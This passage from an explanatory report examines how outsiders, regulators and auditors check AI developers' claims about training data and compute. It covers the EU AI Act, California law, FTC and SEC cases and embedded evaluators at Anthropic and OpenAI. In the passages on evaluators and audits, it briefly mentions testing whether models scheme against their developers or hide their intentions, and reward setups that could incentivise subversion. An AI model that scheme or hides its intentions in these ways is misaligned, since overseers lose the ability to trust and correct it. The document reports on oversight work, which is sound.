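A developer could try to hide its base model by shuffling the neurons, which doesn't change how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another version of their test that first matches the neurons in the two models. It can compare models of different designs, but it no longer gives an exact p-value. *AWM*, a paper from October 2025, took a similar approach and included models that developers had made by expanding a smaller one, which is what HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing. Its method correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Even with no false alarms in 90 pairs, the true false-alarm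 rate could still be about 3%, so an accusation would need more evidence than this one test. Because Huawei released Pangu's weights, anyone can run such tests on it.

Outsiders can compare closed models only by their behaviour. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, mention tests that use a model's answers to assign it to a family when no logs are available. The results are harder to interpret because, as with DeepSeek and ChatGPT, similar answers may come from distillation or from ordinary web pages. Weight comparisons, however, can miss distillation. If DeepSeek had trained a model from scratch on ChatGPT's answers, the model's weights would look independent of OpenAI's, and the test would correctly find no shared ancestry.

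### What a negative result is worth

In the publisher's example, a document had a 5% chance of being in Larkfield's training data before anyone ran the test. The test left 9,880 documents unflagged, and 475 of those were in the training data, so an unflagged document had a 4.8% chance of being there. Larkfield could not reasonably cite the test's failure to flag a document as evidence that it had left the document out.

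Failure to extract a text is nearly as weak a sign that a model wasn't trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B were both trained on Books3, which includes the first Harry Potter book. At the same threshold, Cooper and colleagues extracted 91% of that book from the Llama model but 0.4% from the Pythia model. Books3 also includes *Sandman Slim*, and they extracted less than 0.4% of it from every model in the study. Its author, Richard Kadrey, is the first named plaintiff in the lawsuit against Meta. He relied on Meta's paper and documents his lawyers obtained, because extraction would have given him almost no evidence that Meta had used the book.

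Developers can also influence what these tests find by removing repeated documents before training, paraphrasing their sources, withholding token probabilities or training the model to refuse some requests. Most of these steps have ordinary purposes, but all of them make the tests less likely to detect what a model was trained on. Akgül and colleagues conclude from earlier work that membership inference can neither reliably confirm nor refute the use of a particular record. Long verbatim passages and planted canaries can sometimes confirm that a record was used, but none of these methods lets an outsider reliably show that it wasn't. To show that it left something out, a developer needs evidence from the training itself, such as the step-by-step record that Liu and Sharma (2026) propose in *Training Witnesses*. The developer has to start keeping that record before training begins.

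## Legal duties to report training information truthfully

The law can require a developer to keep records of its training, show them to an official, and pay a fine if they are found to be false. Few laws require all three. A duty to publish puts a training claim on the public record. A power to inspect lets a regulator see documents or systems that the developer would otherwise keep private. A penalty for false statements makes lying expensive, but only if someone can detect the lie. If the law only required publication, Larkfield could leave the books out of its list of sources and still submit a form that looked complete.

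The main laws differ in which of these tools they include. In California, AB 2013 covers training data and SB 53 covers catastrophic risk. The FTC Act is the general US law against deceiving consumers.

| Law | Duty to publish | Power to inspect | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Records, source code, weights | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
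| California AB 2013 | Summary of datasets | None in the law itself | None in the law itself |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | None in the law itself | Up to $1 million, for statements about catastrophic risk |
| FTC Act | None | Documents and testimony during an investigation | Binding orders, with fines for breaking them |
| US securities law | Facts that matter to investors | Documents and testimony during an investigation | Damages, fines and, for deliberate fraud, prison |

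### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU, including an open model, to publish a summary of its training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. The template for the summary covers every stage of training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must list all large public datasets it used, name its web crawlers, and list the top 10% of domains it scraped. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

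The template would have covered some of the disputed data described earlier. A developer that downloaded LibGen would probably have to name it, either as a large public dataset or among its scraped domains. A developer that distilled a competitor's commercial model would have to name that model, so DeepSeek would now have to respond to OpenAI's and Anthropic's distillation claims in a legally required document. The template requires much less detail about licensed data, so Adobe could have described its stock library accurately without mentioning the Midjourney images in it.

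The summary is of little use for checking numbers. Developers don't have to say what share of their data came from each source, and they report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Larkfield could choose the same range whether it had used 2 trillion tokens or 9 trillion.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) tells developers to report accurately, comprehensively and in good faith. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the developer used specific content. This follows *Recital 108* in the Act's preamble, which rules out a work-by-work assessment of the training data for copyright compliance. Because the routine check is mostly of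 form, an official could spot a blank field but not a collection of books missing from Larkfield's list. The Office could still demand records if it suspected a false entry, because the Commission says that all its enforcement powers apply to the summary.

### What developers have published

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 items. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Where the template asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on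 personal information.

These scores, like those of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, are based on what the developer wrote. Correctness is one of the six qualities that Blankvoort and colleagues set out to measure, but their procedure does not compare summaries with the training data. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 100% for transparency about scraped data because it reported using only licensed data, and the template therefore required little more from it. It would have received the same score for the same summary if it had secretly scraped the web.

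Many more summaries appeared around the time the Commission gained the power to impose fines. In early August 2026, the Dublin-based AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and 20 missing ones. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought should have had one. The lab gives most large developers middling to poor grades. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

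Some of the gaps make the summaries harder to check. As of August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the edition. A publisher that knew the edition could search it for its own pages, though finding them would not prove that the developer had kept them after filtering. The AI Accountability Lab also objects to phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether the developer did anything and make the statement very hard to prove false.

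### Compute figures for the regulator

Developers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires this documentation to cover where the data came from, the training FLOP, the training time and the energy used. Outsiders lack this information for most closed models, and the public won't see it because the Commission has to keep it confidential.

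A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of using 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of expecting to, and must give its estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Above that level, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines accept an estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. An honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore describe a model that used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The developer must also document its assumptions, which an inspector can test.

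Under the guidelines, the total also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even examples that the developer discarded, but it excludes failed experiments and the training of a "teacher" model used in distillation. If DeepSeek applied these rules to V3, it would count the compute used to generate R1's answers but not the compute used to train R1. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that such exclusions make compute a less reliable indicator of a model's abilities, since a small model can learn a great deal from a large teacher. A developer could thus accurately report a total below the threshold even if all the compute used to produce the model far exceeded it.

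Developers must also count the compute behind any existing weights they build on. Cursor said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. If so, the total was roughly 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold, although Kimi K2.5 alone was below it. The remark played down Cursor's reliance on Moonshot, but if it is accurate and Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor may have had to notify the Commission. The threshold gives a company a reason to understate its own training, even if it also has a reason to exaggerate it to look like a serious developer.

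### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

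*Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The European Commission can fine a company for negligence as well as intent, so it does not have to prove that anyone lied. It can also fine companies for incomplete answers, which matters because training claims often omit information. The rule on misleading information applies to answers to the Commission. To punish a false public summary, the Commission would have to use its general power to fine developers that break the Act, or ask the developer about the summary and fine it for a false reply.

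It can also inspect models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, it can ask for source code, weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging of what the inspectors do. The regulation gives examples of access but does not mention training data or training logs. Inspectors with the weights could run better versions of the tests described earlier, but they would probably have to request records of chips or data under Article 91.

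CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the draft regulation changed to protect companies' rights of defence and the security of their models. The security concern is reasonable, since a stolen copy of a model's weights could be worth far more than any fine. The final regulation requires outside experts to protect confidential information and lets developers object if an expert is not independent.

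The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the Office is investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries. But the first test of its powers concerns incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission can punish a false training claim, but how readily it will do so is still unclear.

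### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available in the state to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. Among other things, developers must give the datasets' sources or owners, say whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, and state when the data were collected. The law doesn't set a penalty or give anyone the power to inspect. California's attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's general law against unfair business practices.

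The first summaries OpenAI and Anthropic published under California's training data law described their data only in broad terms (PYMNTS, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026). The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on a particular drawing may learn only where a dataset came from and when xAI collected it.

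xAI sued to overturn the law in December 2025, arguing that it was too vague and took trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not find the law constitutional, only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI.

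SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, has a narrow rule against false statements. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

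This rule does not cover most training claims. A developer could invent a token count or training cost without breaking it. The rule probably does cover a false claim to have removed instructions for making pathogens from the training data, because that claim concerns catastrophic risk. It might also cover a false claim that the scoring program never saw a model's reasoning, if the developer used that claim to argue that the reasoning could be trusted when monitoring for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's incomplete account of its training errors in February 2026 would probably have been exempt, because the company did not yet know about the larger error.

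SB 53 also relies on developers' claims about training compute to determine which models it covers. Developers must publish reports on new models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were below that level. The law does not create an inspector to check such statements.

Bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals that would set up federal evaluations of advanced models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might be able to compare a published chip count with the cluster's records, but only if the final law gave them access to training records as well as finished models. Congress had passed none of the three proposals as of early December 2026.

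### Two deception cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against false training claims without a special AI law. It has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. During an investigation, it can demand a developer's internal records, which most outsiders cannot do.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security products and claimed that the software was trained on millions of faces and worked without racial or gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and had created variants of them with software. With twenty variants of each person's picture, a company would have 2 million images and could truthfully advertise "millions of images" but not "millions of faces". The FTC also alleged that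 IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims about bias. Its order, made final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires reliable testing to back such claims.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The company said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned to work only on academic writing. Independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. The final order, issued that August, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products work, to keep that evidence, to tell customers about the settlement and to send the FTC compliance reports.

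Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. Neither had to pay a fine, though breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. The orders deal mainly with how well the products work. In each case, the false training claim mattered because it made the product sound better than it was. The FTC would find it harder to use the same law against a wrong FLOP total in a technical paper, because few customers choose a model on that basis. The law would fit Adobe's claims about Firefly better, since the company used the origin of its data as a selling point.

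### Figures filed for investors

A developer takes a greater legal risk when it puts a figure in a securities filing than in a blog post. To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement contains a false or misleading fact that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving it meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they can show they took reasonable care to check the statement. Investors can sue over a blog post too, but they usually have to prove the company lied or was reckless.

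The SEC has already punished a company for a false claim about the data behind an AI system. Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, said in SEC filings and on its website that its machine-learning models used its clients' data to choose investments. In March 2024 the SEC found that Delphia had no such system, and the company paid $225,000 to settle the case.

AI developers disclose more in their filings about spending than about training runs. MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported spending $189 million on research and development in 2024. Zhipu, another Chinese developer that listed that month, reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan in the same year and said most of it went to computing services. Auditors check such totals against invoices and bank records, so the totals are harder to fake than a number in a model card.

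An audited total of research spending covers every model and experiment in a year, so it can set an upper limit on the cost of one run but cannot confirm a small figure. At $2 per chip-hour, the three weeks of reinforcement learning that MiniMax reported would have cost about $0.5 million, less than 1% of the company's annual research budget. The budget would look much the same if the run had cost five times as much. The comparison is more useful for larger claims. A company that said it had spent $500 million on a training run could not easily reconcile that with a filing that showed total research spending of $200 million.

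### Making developers prove what they did not use

Under current EU rules, copyright owners have to prove that a developer used their work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. They rarely can, because the developer has the data and tests on finished models miss most documents. Several proposals would move some of this burden to the developer.

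In a non-binding resolution in 2026, the European Parliament called for a presumption that a developer has used a work if it has not met its transparency obligations. The developer could rebut this with evidence. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would instead have courts presume use if some indication made it plausible, such as how the developer built the model or what the model produced. A developer could avoid the Parliament's presumption by disclosing fully, but the French bill would help an author even when the developer's disclosures appeared complete.

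The effect of the French version would depend on what courts accepted as an indication of use. A long verbatim passage would be a sound basis for the presumption, but a court that accepted membership inference results would often presume use wrongly. In the publisher's example, Larkfield would have to disprove the use of 95 documents that it had never trained on.

The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena AI developers without first filing a lawsuit, as the writers who sued Meta had to do to obtain its records through discovery. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could ask a court clerk to issue a subpoena for copies of the works or records that identify them. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. This would help owners who suspect that their work was used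 but cannot prove it, though they would still depend on the developer to search its records honestly.

### Trade secrets and feasibility

Developers mainly object that disclosure would help their competitors. xAI told the court that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing similar models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. A competitor might save months of work by learning which data a developer chose and in what mixture. But xAI had to show that the specific information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and the court found its argument too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

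The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, takes the opposing view in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. It argues that companies should not decide by themselves what the public learns about their systems, and that governments need to be able to require accurate information about commercial products. The EU tries to limit the harm from disclosure by asking for less detail about licensed and private data than about public datasets. Trade secrecy is a much stronger objection to publication than to confidential inspection, where the remaining danger is a leak.

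Developers also object that they can't identify the owner of everything they use. A web crawl contains billions of pages, most of which don't reliably name a copyright owner, and in most countries owners don't have to register their works. Small developers would find it hardest to afford the search for owners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed AB 412, a California bill that would have let copyright owners ask developers about the use of their works. The group's *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) called the bill a threat to small developers and welcomed its delay.

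Searching for one work is much easier than listing every owner. If a publisher supplies the text of a novel, a developer that has kept its training data can search for matching passages automatically. The European Commission similarly recommends, on a voluntary basis, that developers tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped particular domains. A text search can miss paraphrases, and it is impossible if the developer has deleted the data. It also covers only the files that the developer chooses to search. If Larkfield kept its books in a separate collection and didn't search it, the company could truthfully report that it had found nothing.

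## Outside reviewers with access to company records

Developers can let outsiders see records that they would never publish. *Nature*'s referees could question DeepSeek about R1 but had no access to its data, and EU inspectors have only just begun to use their powers. Since 2025, a few developers have agreed to let private organisations examine internal records and publish a conclusion. Accountants have long done this with company accounts, and call it assurance.

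### What accountants mean by assurance

In an assurance engagement, a reviewer checks a specific claim made by someone else. The reviewer collects evidence to test the claim against criteria, which are rules for deciding whether it is true, and then writes an opinion that gives either reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the usual standard for annual accounts, the reviewer states that the claim is correct in all material respects, meaning that any remaining errors are too small to change a reader's decision. With limited assurance, the reviewer does less work and states only that nothing came to its attention to suggest the claim was wrong.

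Neither is a guarantee, and a press release can easily make the two sound alike. A reviewer who had read one spreadsheet and spoken to Larkfield's head of data for an hour could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention, so readers need to know how much work the reviewer did.

### Testing one claim

Suppose Larkfield states, "We used no customer data to train this model," and asks a reviewer for an opinion. Larkfield and the reviewer first have to agree on what "customer data" means. It might mean only chats, or it might include uploaded files, ratings and practice problems that another model wrote from the chats. The reviewer's opinion can depend on which definition they use. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI denied accessing specific user data but could not rule out that de-identified data had helped improve its models.

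The reviewer then asks for the data manifest, a list of every file used in training and where it came from. It picks files at random and traces each one back to a contract, a download record or a crawler's log. If a share f of the files contains customer data, the chance that a random sample of n files misses all of it is

(1 − f)^n

A reviewer who checks a random sample of 300 files has about a 5% chance of missing customer data if one file in 100 contains it, but a 97% chance if only one in 10,000 does. To have a 95% chance of catching data that rare, the reviewer would have to check about 30,000 files. Software can search that many, but only for patterns someone has specified.

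Sampling the manifest also can't reveal a file that Larkfield left off it, so auditors work in the opposite direction too. The reviewer would start from the database that holds customers' chats, read the log of who copied data out of it, and follow each copy. If a copy went to the team that prepares training data but isn't on any manifest, Larkfield would need to explain why.

There may also be training runs that nobody has mentioned. Matching the cluster's logs to the rental invoices can rule out a large hidden run but not a small one. Larkfield rented 1,000 chips for 60 days, or 1.44 million chip-hours, which the rental company's invoices should confirm. Suppose the cluster's scheduling software lists 1.2 million hours for the main run and 200,000 for experiments. The remaining 40,000 hours are under 3% of the total, and idle or broken chips could easily account for them. But DeepSeek reported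 only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, so Larkfield could have fitted eight runs of that size into the remaining hours, each using customer chats.

Interviews help the reviewer decide where to look. An engineer might mention that the team once tried training on a batch of support tickets, and the reviewer can then look for the files. Staff are likely to speak more frankly without a manager in the room. The reviewer might give reasonable assurance that the main run used no customer data, but only limited assurance about everything else Larkfield trained.

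### AVERI's four levels

The most detailed plan for auditing AI developers comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, who also worked on the 2020 report about verifiable claims, is at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The paper gives a training compute figure as an example of something an auditor might verify, and proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", with very rough cost estimates:

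| Level | Time and cost | Evidence about training | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements about its training process | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, records of how the company allocated its chips | Undisclosed runs and problems outside the samples |
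| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Training data, detailed logs, full accounts of compute use | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an auditor would mostly have to take a training claim on trust. At level 2, it could test a figure for a known run, for example by comparing DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours with records of how the company allocated its cluster. An auditor could report that a company had done no undisclosed run above an agreed size only at level 3.

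Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at present, but guess that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The audits they recommend now could therefore find errors in a developer's declaration, but could not establish that it was complete.

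A $1 million audit would have added almost a fifth to the $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek reported for V3, but it would add less than 1% to the cost of a roughly $160 million run of 10^26 FLOP.

The proposal is also limited to safety and security claims. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour of AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor following it would have reason to check whether a developer had removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data, but not whether Adobe had trained Firefly on Midjourney's images. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which review AI companies' models and practices, so they know the work well but also stand to benefit if more of it is done.

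### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". METR is supposed to see such information on the public's behalf. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team's six members have company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

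The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the compute data to estimate how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, not to check a published figure.

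Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't judge METR's reasoning for themselves.

Redaction would be much less of a problem if METR were checking a claim that Anthropic had already made public. In December, a month after METR's report, Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A reviewer with the compute records for each model could confirm or contradict that in one sentence, without revealing any new figure.

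METR's earlier work suggests that it would report an error. Reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. It judged the evidence in that section inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. For the August report, METR also had a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both criticisms were published even though Anthropic had the right to redact.

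### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings. OpenAI may redact confidential information from what the assessors publish and ask them to delay publication. The individual terms differ:

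| Assessor | Access related to training | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training | Two reports; OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, model transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
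| Transluce | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Model internals, used to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

One of the four claims that Apollo will assess is fully about training: "Training did not incentivize subversion." To test it, Apollo can look at what OpenAI rewarded and how the model changed from one checkpoint to the next. A reviewer with such records might have found the errors that gave Anthropic's scoring code access to its models' reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for this kind of access because tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier in its development.

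The assessors' stated tasks do not include checking token counts, compute totals, costs or data licences. OpenAI is opening some of its training data to reviewers who will search it for bad incentives. That search won't help a novelist find out whether the company used a particular book, nor will it help Tristan Buckmaster, the mathematician who asked OpenAI whether it had trained on unpublished drafts.

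Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

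The rule on conversations with staff matters most for training claims. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned an undeclared dataset, Apollo would have to find the files or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. A careful reader would learn something from that, but much less than from the remark itself.

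### A data certificate and a carbon footprint

Smaller reviews can more directly check the claims that authors and customers care about. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, certifies generative models trained without unlicensed copyrighted work. All the training data must be licensed by contract, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain, or owned by the developer. The developer must also have a sound process for checking rights and keep records of the training data used for each model. A developer that relies on fair use, as Meta did in the authors' lawsuit, cannot qualify.

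These criteria are clear, but Fairly Trained works mainly from the developer's written submission, so its certificate depends heavily on the developer's honesty. The certification is closer to limited assurance than to a search of the developer's files. Bria AI, which scored 100% for transparency about scraped data in the review of EU summaries, was also among the first companies that Fairly Trained certified. The two results only weakly support each other because both rely on Bria's own account of its data.

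In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a study of the environmental footprint of its model Mistral Large 2. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, and estimated the total at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the work against international standards for life-cycle analysis and a French method for measuring the impact of AI.

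That total covers training plus 18 months of use, and Mistral did not publish the split, so readers cannot tell what training alone emitted. Mistral also did not publish the chip-hours or electricity use that an outsider would need to repeat the calculation. It called the result a first approximation, partly because chip manufacturers publish too little about the impact of making their products. The reviewers' involvement is a good reason to trust the method, but a weaker reason to trust the inputs, which came largely from Mistral.

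### Objections, and what auditors do about them

Auditors usually take their fees from the companies they audit, and may go easy on a client whose fees they depend on. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard to show the danger of depending on a few large clients. They say reviewers should disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and, from level 3 upward, take no money from the companies they audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both AI companies supply free computing. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

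A reviewer can refuse payment and still not be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR employees' social ties to AI companies might disqualify them under accountants' rules. METR has acknowledged such ties. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner can stay even if the bank objects. Only a law could change that. Without one, the public would at least know if a developer expelled its reviewers.

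A developer can also choose what reviewers see. It might offer its best-documented model, or agree to a review of safety tests but leave out its data sources. When evidence is missing, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Transluce has adopted part of this approach and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. This helps when a reviewer thought to request the access, but not with questions that were outside the agreement from the start, which at OpenAI include most claims about training.

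Secrecy is a less serious objection than it first appears, since accountants don't publish their working papers either. But in the United States, a public board set up after Enron's collapse inspects auditors' files and can punish careless work. AI reviewers have no equivalent, though Brundage and colleagues propose creating one. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful but keeps them within the same organisation. The effect of secrecy also varies from review to review. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so. In its November report on Anthropic, METR could not show most of its best evidence.

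Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and the science is too young to have settled methods. This is a strong objection to auditing whether a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing training claims. People can count tokens, chip-hours and dollars, and the methods for checking totals against logs and logs against invoices are old.

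That also makes the shortage of experts less serious here. Few people can judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and governments all want to hire them. Checking a chip-hours total requires ordinary auditors who can trace purchases, plus someone who understands cluster scheduling software. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for specialised work.

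When reviewers check training claims, the hardest objection to answer is that the company wrote the records. In METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, all the non-public evidence came from Anthropic, through existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with employees. An auditor can look for contradictions between documents that different teams wrote at different times. Inventing a consistent set would take many people and a lot of work, but changing one total in one log would be easy.

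Financial auditors try to get their most important evidence directly from third parties, such as the client's bank, because documents the client provides may be false. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor had for years relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking the bank. Someone auditing Larkfield could likewise write to the company that rented out the chips and to the electricity supplier, but neither would know what Larkfield had trained on. To check that, the auditor needs Larkfield's own logs and a way to confirm that nobody has altered them since the training run.

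## Signed training records and hardware attestation

An auditor who reads a total in Larkfield's training log needs to know that nobody has changed it since it was recorded. Cryptography can provide that assurance with little overhead, but it can't show that the total was correct to begin with. Several research groups are trying to solve this problem with processors that sign a statement about the software they run.

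### Hashes, signatures and logs

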